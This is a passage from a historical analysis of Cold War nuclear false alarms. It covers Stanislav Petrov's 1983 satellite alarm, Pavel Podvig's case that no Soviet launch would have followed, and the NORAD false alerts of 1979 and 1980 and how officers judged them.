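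Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors by staying silent. Podvig writes that the computer automatically sent it to the command post of the early-warning army, and that it apparently went on to the General Staff. In 2000 he and his co-authors had called this only a possibility, based on Petrov's memory of callers asking him for more information. Podvig has since added that, according to histories of the warning system, alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly.

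Petrov declined to confirm a warning that was already on its way and sent his own assessment after it. This still counts as a refusal in the sense used here, since the computer was prompting him to confirm the warning, but he was also doing his job, because the centre existed partly to check satellite warnings before anyone acted on them. When Shuster brought up his heroism, Petrov replied, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job."

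### What rests on Petrov's word

Colonel-General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces, is a second source for the alarm itself. He made the incident public after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Podvig relies on his 1993 memoirs for the investigation. But the familiar details from the control room come from Petrov: the panic, the shouting, the even odds and the reasons for his decision.

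Petrov's accounts are not entirely consistent. In 2015 he told Shuster that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. In an Associated Press interview that year, he said he had no time to think about that and was only trying to judge how reliable the computer's information was. He was recalling a few minutes of fear more than 30 years later, so the inconsistency is little reason to doubt that he made the report, but it is a reason to be careful with any explanation that depends on exactly what he was thinking.

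Petrov was also convinced that any of his fellow officers would have reported the alarm as a real attack. The view that he was pivotal depends on this, but he was guessing about colleagues who were never in his position. Another officer would have seen the same images, which showed no missile, and had the same reasons to distrust a new system. Korducki, however, quotes Podvig as saying that it took "courage and guts" to contradict a computer system that the Soviet military was very proud of.

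Petrov's superiors first praised him, then questioned him repeatedly and finally reprimanded him for errors in the logbook. The reprimand concerned his paperwork, so it doesn't show that he broke a rule about alarms. Petrov told interviewers that the investigators had wanted a scapegoat, because blaming an officer was easier than admitting that the military had rushed faulty equipment into service. According to the Associated Press, he received no reward because one would have drawn attention to the satellites' failure.

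Despite the same embarrassment, the state made Votintsev a Hero of Socialist Labour on 17 February 1984, less than five months after the false alarm, according to the memorial volume *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility") (Поздеев, 2019). The citation praised his services to the country's defence in general and did not link the award to the incident. Votintsev had not supported Petrov at the time, but Petrov gave him credit for later revealing what had happened. Petrov said he would otherwise have forgotten it "like a bad dream".

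### Podvig's case that no launch would have followed

Since 2022, Podvig has argued that Petrov made the right call but did not avert a nuclear war. His argument begins with Soviet strategy in the late 1960s, when rival missile designers disagreed so bitterly about how the country should use its missiles that people called the dispute the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending a "deep second strike", the Soviet term for absorbing an attack before retaliating. The planners considered launch on warning and rejected it.

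Podvig gives two main reasons for their choice. First, American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so Soviet leaders did not have to fire quickly or lose their forces. Second, they could accept heavy losses. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

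The second reason was geography. The United States had radars in Greenland and England, far forward of its own territory. The Soviet Union had nowhere comparable to put radars, so it would detect incoming missiles on radar too late for leaders to confirm the attack, decide and fire. The satellites gave 15 minutes more warning, but this helped only if leaders were willing to act on the satellites alone, without waiting for radar confirmation.

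Three levels of command above Petrov could each assess the alarm: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the General Staff could start the procedure for a response. The early-warning army also ran the radars, through units separate from Petrov's at Serpukhov-15, so its command post could compare the satellite and radar evidence better than he could.

If all three levels had believed the alarm, the General Staff would have contacted the political leadership over a secure conference line. Podvig believes that the call had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and that the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Based on a warning, they could have issued at most a "preliminary command". The equipment that carried launch orders to the missiles was physically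 disconnected in peacetime. The preliminary command connected it but did not fire anything, so leaders might have been fairly willing to give it.

Under the procedure Podvig describes, Soviet leaders had to wait for positive confirmation of an attack before ordering a launch. This normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even then they could choose not to respond, and they might have treated a single explosion as an accident. On the night of 26 September there would have been no explosions to detect, so the procedure would have ended without a launch whatever Petrov had reported.

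Podvig also offers as evidence two earlier false alarms, neither of which led anyone to start the launch procedure. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the main computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show a visiting party official how the system worked. The computer displayed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The command centre of the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. In March 1979, a computer treated the track of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack.

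In the 1978 case, a higher command post caught an error that the officers at the site had missed. This was in one respect a harder test than the one in 1983, because the false data came from the radar system itself. But seven minutes was a small margin, and if Soviet forces had been ready to launch on warning, the cancellation might have come too late.

### How well the case holds up

Podvig has not always described Soviet policy in this way. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), he called launch on warning an important part of both countries' deterrence policies. Translation explains part of the difference. The article's Russian text used a term for striking back while an attack is in progress, which Podvig now translates as "launch under attack". American and Russian specialists have often misunderstood each other because the Russian term can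 refer to a launch after the first explosions.

Translation does not explain the whole change. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), Podvig used "launch on warning" in its strict sense and wrote that both governments had apparently thought the option worth its risks. He also warned that a false alarm is the hardest kind of accident to guard against. A command system can recognize an unauthorized launch because the steps look wrong, but after a false warning every step looks exactly as it would in a real attack. Podvig did not rule out a Soviet launch on warning. He accepted that Soviet forces were technically able to do it, but argued that their plans did not rely on it and that using it would have been extremely risky.

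In the early 1980s the Soviet military also began moving from plans for a deep second strike to plans for launch under attack. This gave early warning a larger role and left leaders less time after the first explosions. At least on Podvig's account, the new plans still required explosions before a launch, so the change weakens his argument only if practice had gone further than the plans he describes.

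His evidence for those plans is thin in places. He writes that documents on Soviet accidents are "virtually nonexistent" and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. His account of the launch procedure relies heavily on a book by Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet missile forces. Memoirs and official plans can show what officers expected to do but are less useful for predicting what frightened leaders would have done.

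The tension of 1983 is the strongest objection to Podvig's confidence. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing its Able Archer exercise. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and had long feared an American surprise attack. Tom Nichols, a retired professor at the US Naval War College, told Korducki that 1983 was "just one thing after another", unlike the short crisis of 1962.

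According to Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, NORAD gave equal weight to evidence from satellites, radars and intelligence about an enemy's intentions. Signs of attack from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, he explained, one false satellite alarm could therefore be enough, because the intelligence already pointed to war. If Soviet officers reasoned the same way, the fears of that autumn could have taken the place of radar confirmation.

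Nobody has shown that Soviet procedures worked like this, and Podvig draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, so they found a sudden attack hard to believe. Petrov reasoned this way despite the tension of those weeks, but he was a technical officer who distrusted the warning system, and Andropov might have reacted differently. Andropov's illness might have delayed a decision until the radars had shown the alarm to be false, or it might have left more of the decision to the marshals.

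To launch, even a frightened leadership would have had to do several unlikely things in less than half an hour: accept a warning of five missiles as the start of a war, ignore the radars, abandon the planned wait for explosions and complete both stages of the launch procedure. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches instead of five. According to Podvig's 2002 history, the Soviet system had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, but the military never required it to detect isolated launches. Officers therefore had little reason to trust it when it reported five.

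Hoffman's book is often cited against Podvig's view, but the disagreement is not really about the events of the night, since Podvig takes much of his account from Hoffman's interview with Petrov. The Independent's review, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, states that the Soviet Union would have "readied" missiles for launch if not for Petrov. Even if that is true, readying missiles is close to what Podvig means by a preliminary command and falls well short of a nuclear war.

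### If Petrov had confirmed the attack

The effect of a wrong report depends on how much evidence Soviet leaders would have demanded before they fired. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press they would have waited for radar to confirm an attack. Podvig believes they would have waited longer, until there were explosions.

| What leaders needed before firing | What would have exposed the false alarm | What Petrov's report could have affected |
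|---|---|---|
| A satellite warning alone | Someone's doubts about the satellites, within minutes | Possibly the launch itself |
| Confirmation by radar | Empty radar screens, about 15 minutes after the first alarm | How seriously leaders took the alarm in the meantime |
| Nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | No explosions after about 30 minutes | Whether leaders gave the preliminary command |

Petrov's decision could have prevented a launch only if Soviet leaders would have fired on a satellite warning alone, and there is little evidence that they would have. Dvorkin and Podvig disagree about the procedure, but under either version sunlight on clouds could not have caused a launch by itself, because it cannot produce a radar track or an explosion.

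If Petrov had wrongly reported that the attack was real, the alarm would most likely have been longer and more frightening. The army's command post would have had an officer's confirmation as well as the computer's warning. Officers there and at the General Staff would have had to decide whether to wake the political leaders, and they might have woken them before the radars could show whether missiles were coming. Some minutes later, with no missiles on the radar, someone would probably have cancelled the alarm, as in 1978.

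A preliminary command would have been more dangerous. It would have removed a physical barrier to launch while leaders believed that missiles were on the way, so a second mistake, such as a false report of an explosion, could have had much worse consequences. According to Podvig, it also allowed a reserve command post to order retaliation if it detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The General Staff might also have raised the readiness of its forces, and American intelligence could have noticed this and misread it, as each side was liable to do that autumn. A false report could have led to war in any of these ways, but each required at least one further error, and nobody has produced evidence that Soviet commanders were close to taking the first step in any of them.

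Podvig has found no sign that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, but this is weak evidence while the General Staff's records for that night remain closed. Nobody without access to the Russian archives knows whether the officers there had already dismissed the warning before Petrov's assessment reached them, whether anyone told Andropov, or how long the alarm lasted at the highest levels of command. The commission's report to the defence minister could answer some of these questions.

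## Who stopped the NORAD false alerts of 1979 and 1980

Historians know what happened in Petrov's control room mainly from his own account. The American false alerts of 1979 and 1980 left much better records, including memos to President Carter, a chronology by NORAD staff and two reports to Congress. The records give the times of some events to the minute, but they identify the officers at the displays only by job title, and none of those officers became famous.

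### The test data of 9 November 1979

In November 1979 NORAD was testing software for 427M, its main computer system. The project had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and was five years behind schedule, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress. On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack from the test appeared on the live displays, and the computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

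Harold Brown described the next few minutes in the memo to Carter that Odom forwarded. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedure for a mass raid. The deputy director for operations at the NMCC convened a threat assessment conference. Within about a minute, officers at SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD had noticed that the display did not match the sensors. The conference participants judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm, and nobody involved the president.

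The Air Force Historical Foundation gives slightly different times. It says the test data went into the live system for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to assess that there was no attack. Brown may have counted only until the conference reached its view, while the foundation may have counted until NORAD issued a formal assessment.

A National Security Archive headline is almost certainly wrong in saying that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. If it were right, somebody other than NORAD would have had to stop the alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives the same eight minutes and nearly the same wording, but reports that NORAD assessed that "no strategic attack was underway". The headline may simply be missing the word "no". Brown's memo supports the foundation's account, and so does the sequence of events, because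 a threat that NORAD had confirmed should have led to a missile attack conference.

The State Department later told NATO allies that NORAD had sent up the ten fighters because of an earlier alert. There had been no earlier alert, according to Scott Sagan, whose research the National Security Archive cites.

Accounts disagree about whether the nuclear forces also reacted. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says the bomber and missile forces went on "full alert". But Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force.

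Brown had reason to play down the incident, but he was writing in secret to a president who could have checked with SAC. Wright also repeats the inaccurate story that a technician loaded a training tape. SAC did send bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980, and later writers may have wrongly placed that detail in November. Forden claims only that the Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning of a massive attack. This is compatible with Brown's memo, since a crew can receive a warning without going to a higher level of alert.

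The most alarming version comes from the American military. Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that the command centres notified the president, American nuclear forces began to prepare, and Soviet forces noticed and did the same. Smith was a public affairs writer describing the unit that now keeps test data away from live systems, and his story makes the unit's work look vital. Brown's memo contradicts him about the American forces. Senator Hart visited NORAD that December and asked why nobody had informed Carter at the time, so Carter evidently received no warning during the alert.

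A NORAD review board spent four months looking for the cause of the 1979 false alert. Its last test, in February 1980, again failed to reproduce the fault in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

Test data entered the warning network as real data twice more in March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, engineers were testing a west coast radar that was not yet in service, and its computer processed a simulated missile as a real one. The next day, during a test of a satellite ground station, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position and sent out test data as real. A second memo in the same file attributes the error to a mistaken order from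 another station. NORAD convened a missile display conference each time, and no forces reacted.

Brown had assured Carter in November that the ban on unannounced test connections had made a recurrence impossible. The March errors had a different cause, but they show how hard it was to keep test data off the live lines. Advance notice helped people recognise the error. Everyone involved in the 6 March test had known about it for 72 hours, and they were all on an open voice line when the false data appeared.

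### The faulty circuit of 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, at random and differently for each post. This explains displays of 2, 200 and 2,020 missiles, but not two other displays, of 9,000 and 6, which the official accounts leave unexplained.

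The first false display, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and the alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense memo of 7 June that nobody took any alert action, although NORAD began a technical investigation.

The alert of 3 June began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time and lasted 33 minutes. The timeline below combines Brown's memo, the senators' report and *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper. Times are approximate because the sources sometimes differ by a minute or so.

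| Minutes from the first false display | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2 | SAC: clear soon afterwards | SAC sounded the klaxon, and bomber and tanker crews started their engines |
| 3 to 4 | Clear | NORAD reported all clear; SAC had the engines shut down but kept the crews aboard |
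| 6 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 14 to 15 | Pentagon: soon afterwards, 220 ICBMs | The NMCC convened a missile display conference; NORAD assessed the data as false |
| 18 | Last false displays | |
| 24 | | The NMCC convened a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 29 | | NORAD formally reported no confidence in the warning |
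| 32 to 33 | | The conference ended, then SAC's alert |

NORAD rejected the warning four times in half an hour, but the alert continued after the first three. The data were also hard to believe. The Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs that had all already landed, yet officers there could see that the Pentagon, one of the most likely targets, had not been hit.

The false displays had stopped about six minutes before the duty officer convened the threat assessment conference. This gives some support to the senators' view that the conference was a way to close the incident. But the conference also led to new precautions. Pacific Command's plane took off because a conference had convened, not because anyone there had evidence of an attack. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive.

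At an air base near Washington, the president's command plane had taxied into position for take-off. According to a White House copy of the Pentagon's fact sheet, published by the National Security Archive, the missiles had by then disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold in place. The *New York Times* reported two weeks later that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert and that submarine crews had also received word, but the fact sheet mentions neither.

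### The same alarm three days later

NORAD returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the error. On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds, the Pentagon's screen showed 6 missiles and the Maryland centre's showed 2,020.

Two minutes later SAC sounded the klaxon again, and crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD reported that the sensors showed nothing, and the missile display conference ended about four minutes after the first false display. The false numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC ended its own alert 17 minutes after the alarm began.

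The officers on the conference call had learned from the false alert of 3 June and settled the one on 6 June in a few minutes. Odom's memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980), reports that the response did not escalate to a threat assessment conference and that the president's command plane did not move. GAO's audit lists such a conference for 6 June, but Odom's memo and the senators' count both contradict it.

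SAC reacted as it had three days earlier because its instructions had not changed. Brown explained to Carter that SAC alerted its crews "even when the data is known to be ambiguous". Bomber crews therefore started their engines in response to a fault that NORAD was trying to reproduce. The step was easy to reverse, but it shows that people can act on a warning system's output even when they know the system is broken.

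### How often alarms went this far

Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 dealt with possible threats to North America.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects: the falling rocket body off Oregon and the Soviet training launch of March 1980. The March conference ended after five minutes because the missiles were going to land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC still changed its readiness and the president's command plane began to roll, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive.

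The other two threat assessment conferences followed the internal failures of 9 November and 3 June. Of the 147 possibly threatening detections, about one in 70 led to such a conference. In the same 18 months, false data from tests or faulty equipment entered the network at least six times (on 9 November, 5 and 6 March, 28 May, and 3 and 6 June), and two of those incidents led to a conference. The comparison is rough, and the true share for internal faults was probably lower, because nobody recorded minor equipment faults before June 1980. But an internal fault could falsely indicate hundreds of missiles at once, and officers had far less practice with such faults than with stray heat sources.

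### Brzezinski's call at three in the morning

In the most famous story about these alerts, the warning nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that he heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before he meant to call the president, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems had detected no launches.

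When the National Security Archive published Gates's account in 2012, it dated the incident he describes to 9 November 1979, as does Gizmodo. Kimball and the Chatham House study date it to 3 June 1980.

The 3 a.m. hour in Brzezinski's story is hard to reconcile with the November date. UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's analysts saw the apparent attack on their monitors at 3 a.m., but 3 a.m. in Colorado is 5 a.m. in Washington, and the hour may have come from Brzezinski's story. An early press report, summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), said that the alert had come "yesterday morning" and had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. Reporters do not usually call the middle of the night "morning", though officials may have wanted to hide the call from them.

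Several details fit June better than November. The threat assessment conference on 3 June ran from about 2:49 to 2:57 a.m. SAC's bomber crews had started their engines, whereas Brown reported no such step in November. SAC's displays showed 2,020 missiles that night and the Pentagon's showed 200, a total close to Gates's 2,200. The November screens showed 1,400, if the Archive's headline is right.

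But Gates also blamed exercise tapes in the computer, which points to November, and he had reason to remember that incident well because he drafted one version of the American reply to Brezhnev's protest about it. It is also hard to see why Odom would have reported an all-out attack in June, since every command post doubted the data by the time the conference convened.

Odom's papers do not settle the date. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski about the 4 a.m. call of 3 October. The rules technically required the duty officer to bring Brzezinski into a higher-level call, and the Pentagon considered doing so. The memo shows that a night alarm could reach Odom without reaching Brzezinski. Odom also monitored the conference call of 3 June, which he described as "eerie". When he wrote to Brzezinski on 6 June about the second alarm, he mentioned the 3 June call but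 did not hint that he had woken Brzezinski during it.

June is the more likely date if the call happened roughly as Gates described, but Brzezinski or Gates may have merged two or three incidents. The claim that Carter was one minute from receiving a telephone call is therefore much less certain than the times in the NORAD records. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was "convinced we had to hit back" and held off only because Odom told him in time that the other warning systems had detected nothing, so the story does not make Brzezinski the person who refused.

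### Brezhnev's protest

On 14 November 1979, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev to Carter. Brezhnev was disturbed by the false alarm, and especially by reports that nobody had told Carter or the Secretary of Defense about it. Historians do not know whether Soviet intelligence detected the alert or Soviet leaders learned of it from American newspapers. The message referred only to "reports", so it is not evidence that Soviet forces reacted at the time.

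In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the protest as "not a serious communication". He thought Moscow was starting a propaganda campaign with NATO's decision the following month on new missiles in Europe in mind, and he wanted a sharp reply. Pentagon officials found Gates's draft too soft. Marshall Shulman at the State Department told Odom there was no reason to send another protest now, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin.

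Shulman objected in a memo that the National Security Archive has published. He asked whether Americans would not be worried if a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. He proposed telling Brezhnev that his concern was understandable and that the incident showed the safeguards worked. He also noticed that American procedures did not provide for telling the Secretary of State about an all-out attack, and suggested that someone question this.

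Secretary of State Cyrus Vance approved the sharper version of the US reply to Brezhnev by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. A fairly junior American official delivered it to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. It did not address Brezhnev's point that there should be "no errors in such matters". The Soviets replied that they had raised a "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

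Moscow raised the subject again after the June alerts, when Dobrynin asked Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, about them on 16 June 1980. Muskie told him that false signals could not create a danger of war because of the "interposition of human judgment". This was close to what Brown was telling Carter, but a Soviet official could not verify it.

### The repairs

NORAD then got a separate test centre, much like the one that officials had earlier refused to fund. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months, and the centre began operating in September 1980. It cost $16 million, according to GAO.

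Several laboratories studied tarnish on the pins of the suspect chip and ruled it out as the cause of the June fault, although investigators still blamed the chip. GAO put more weight on the system's design and blamed the false messages on poor checks of what NORAD was sending out. Chips eventually fail in any large computer system, but this fault could look like a Soviet attack because NORAD tested its lines with blank attack warnings.

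NORAD therefore removed the space for a number of missiles from the routine message. It also added a display showing its own staff what the other command posts were receiving, and required its commander to release every outgoing warning. SAC changed its rules too and, according to Budura, would now raise its readiness only after NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or the sensors supplied supporting data directly.

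The new SAC rule made needless klaxon alerts less likely but would somewhat delay the response to a real attack. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one, and he told Carter he was determined to prevent this.

The changes seem to have helped. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had kept failing after 1980, but that these failures did not trigger alert measures. Smith reports no comparable accident in any test that the new test-control unit has overseen since 1980, though this is the unit's own account.

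### Who ended each alert

People at three command posts, rather than a single officer, stopped the alert of November 1979. They noticed at about the same time that the display did not match the sensor data, and they combined their evidence on the conference call. If the deputy director at the Pentagon had believed the display, officers at SAC and NORAD would still have had reasons to contradict him. He could have brought the president into a missile attack conference, but he could not have ordered a launch.

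In June 1980, NORAD's staff could truthfully answer each time that they saw no attack, and SAC and the Pentagon could check the direct sensor displays. Part of the credit for stopping these alerts belongs to whoever decided years earlier to send some sensor data straight to the command posts. The officers still had to look at those displays, trust them over the numbers from NORAD, and tell one another what they saw.

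They did this well, but the senior controller at SAC, whose actions the records describe in most detail, followed procedure on 3 June and sent the crews to their aircraft. SAC's commander soon ordered the engines off. The closest thing to an individual refusal that night was the senior watch officer's decision to stop the president's command plane, a Boeing 747, from taking off. Nobody has suggested that this decision prevented a war.

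## How the officers reasoned and what the alert rules left out

Under the alert rules, officers had to establish whether a sensor or display had reported a launch and how much to trust the report. The officers who rejected false alarms also considered how likely an attack was that day and whether a real one would look like what they saw on the screen.

### What counted as confidence

NORAD's staff made several checks before they declared a threat, according to *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant. When data suggested a launch, staff in separate centres inside Cheyenne Mountain telephoned the sensor site to confirm the signal, compared the object with more than 4,000 already in space, and looked up solar activity. Intelligence staff added anything they knew that might explain the signal. NORAD's commander then combined the answers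 into one judgment. Blair and Panofsky (2007) write that warning crews had only three minutes to reach a preliminary conclusion.

Most of these checks were meant to catch detection errors. They could show that a supposed missile was a satellite or a patch of glare, but they were less useful for deciding whether a real missile was part of an attack.

Formally, each higher level of conference required more evidence. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that one type of sensor was enough for a missile display conference, but that a second type had to corroborate it before a threat assessment conference. NORAD would then declare high or low confidence, and only high confidence would bring in the president. In practice, however, officers convened threat assessment conferences in June 1978 and October 1979 on data from a single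 radar.

Under the rule Bruce Blair described, intelligence about enemy intentions could take the place of a second type of sensor. In a crisis, one type of sensor could therefore be enough for high confidence in an attack, even if the other was working normally and had detected nothing. The rule gave officers no way to lower their confidence in response to evidence that there was no attack.

Blair found that NORAD was also worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), which quotes him, adds that Russian doctrine was somewhat similar, since in a crisis Russia could consider a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of its warning or command systems.

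### The radar alert of 3 October 1979

The clearest case of an officer setting a rule aside because of the evidence began at an ageing radar on Mount Hebo, Oregon, one of three on the west coast that watched for submarine-launched missiles. Detachment 2 of the 14th Missile Warning Squadron operated it, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Early on 3 October 1979, the radar registered a launch with "high confidence" and predicted that the missile would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

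At 4 a.m. Washington time, the Pentagon's command centre connected Colonel Odom to a threat assessment conference. He heard NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left before impact. According to the memo Odom wrote that day, the duty officer should "technically" have started a further call, NUCFLASH, to bring in Zbigniew Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

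The officers at the centre considered making the call. The duty officer decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

The rules called for a telephone call to three senior people, and the duty officer declined to make it. This fits the definition of a refusal better than most of what American officers did in those years, although the stakes were modest. Odom seems to have approved. He told Brzezinski that the White House switchboard could have put Brzezinski and President Carter on the line instantly, but they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made".

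The phrase "high confidence in the system" probably misled more than it helped, because NORAD was reporting how well its equipment was working when the officers on the call needed to know how likely an attack was. A few weeks earlier, PARCS, a large radar in North Dakota, had also reported a track with high confidence. Odom wrote that the report was accurate, but the radar was tracking a space object falling out of orbit.

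Nobody was sure what the Mount Hebo radar had detected. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that there was no evidence of a malfunction and that further investigation had made a falling Soviet space object look less probable. The software should also have distinguished such an object from a missile. He thought officials might remain "indefinitely uncertain" about the cause. A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body near the end of its orbit, without mentioning these doubts. Investigators may have settled the question in the meantime, or the senators may have been given the original guess as if it were a finding.

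The duty officer's reasoning would have been dangerous if the missile had been real and aimed at a city. A single radar might be the only one in a position to see a missile, and waiting for the impact time to pass would have left no time to act. The predicted impact point made the delay easier to accept, though Odom does not say whether it influenced the decision. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes a 2011 US Strategic Command definition under which the zone for missile threats to North America extends only 100 nautical miles from the coast, so the track might not have counted as a threat unless American forces were nearby.

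### Reasons to disbelieve an alarm

Officers most often disbelieved an alert because another sensor should have detected the attack and had not, as with the missing second radar. The order in which sensors detect a missile strengthened this reasoning. Satellites should detect a launch almost at once, the newer coastal radars should detect a submarine-launched missile two to five minutes after launch, and the northern radars should detect an ICBM within ten minutes. PARCS would detect an ICBM only near the end of its flight.

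Only PARCS reported a threat on 21 June 1978. If the attack had been real, the missiles would have had to pass every other sensor unnoticed. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference at 4:42 p.m. and ended it seven minutes later, after NORAD found a computer mistake. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, wrote that the position of PARCS in the sequence had made an attack very unlikely "from the beginning".

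A blank display is evidence against an attack only if the sensor is working and has had time to detect one. The Soviet radars could not help Petrov in the first minutes because any missiles would still have been below their horizon. The American officers had stronger evidence in November 1979. Brown's memo, which Odom forwarded, confirms that the sensors were working normally.

An enemy might also interfere with a sensor. Odom (1978), in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*, noted that Carter seemed unaware of some of the warning satellites' vulnerabilities, which came up in connection with Soviet laser research. A president who did not know about them could be more reassured by a blank satellite display than he should be.

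Other officers rejected an alarm because the data did not look like an attack, as in June 1980, when the numbers on the screens changed erratically. Missiles in flight do not disappear and then reappear in numbers a hundred times larger, and posts receiving the same message should see the same number. This reasoning does not depend on politics, so it should work about as well in a crisis as in peacetime. Its weakness is that the officers had never seen a real attack and could only compare the display with what they had learned to expect.

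Distrust of the equipment is a weaker reason for dismissing an alarm. Petrov doubted the new Soviet satellites. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that in November 1979 they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset. But a poor system may still report a real launch. An officer who gives its alarm no weight is left with the chance of attack that existed before it sounded, which is higher in a crisis than on an ordinary night.

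Sometimes the missiles were real and the officers had to find an innocent explanation. On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the warning system detected Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Launches there were not unusual, but the area where one missile might come down, called its "fan", included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Checking the sensors could not end the alarm, because the sensors had detected real missiles. The alarm ended only when officers had worked out where the missiles would land. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the officers might have avoided the threat assessment conference, but he judged it prudent after listening to the call.

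Experienced commanders could disagree about what counted as innocent. Two or three Soviet missile submarines regularly patrolled off the East Coast, and General Richard Ellis, the head of SAC, thought this pointed to a danger of surprise attack. Admiral Harry Train, who commanded American forces in the Atlantic, disagreed. According to Odom's *Weekly Report* to Brzezinski (1979), Train argued that it would be more alarming if the submarines disappeared. Officers trained by the two men might have read the same submarine movement in opposite ways. By some accounts, Arkhipov faced a simpler version of the problem aboard B-59 and recognized that the Americans were signalling to the submarine.

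The best-known reason is Petrov's. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), he later said his main reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This was a fair guess about American planning. Odom's *Key Points from Your SAC NORAD Trip* (August 1978) described American forces as well designed for "a single large retaliatory attack", but planning for smaller ones as "rudimentary at best". However, Odom was writing about retaliation, and five years before Petrov's alarm. The plans could have changed since then, and Petrov had no way to know whether they had.

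### Why a rare event makes alarms hard to believe

These reasons carry more weight when an attack is unlikely to begin with, and a short calculation shows how much more. It uses Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds of an attack:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of that evidence in an attack ÷ chance of it in a false alarm)

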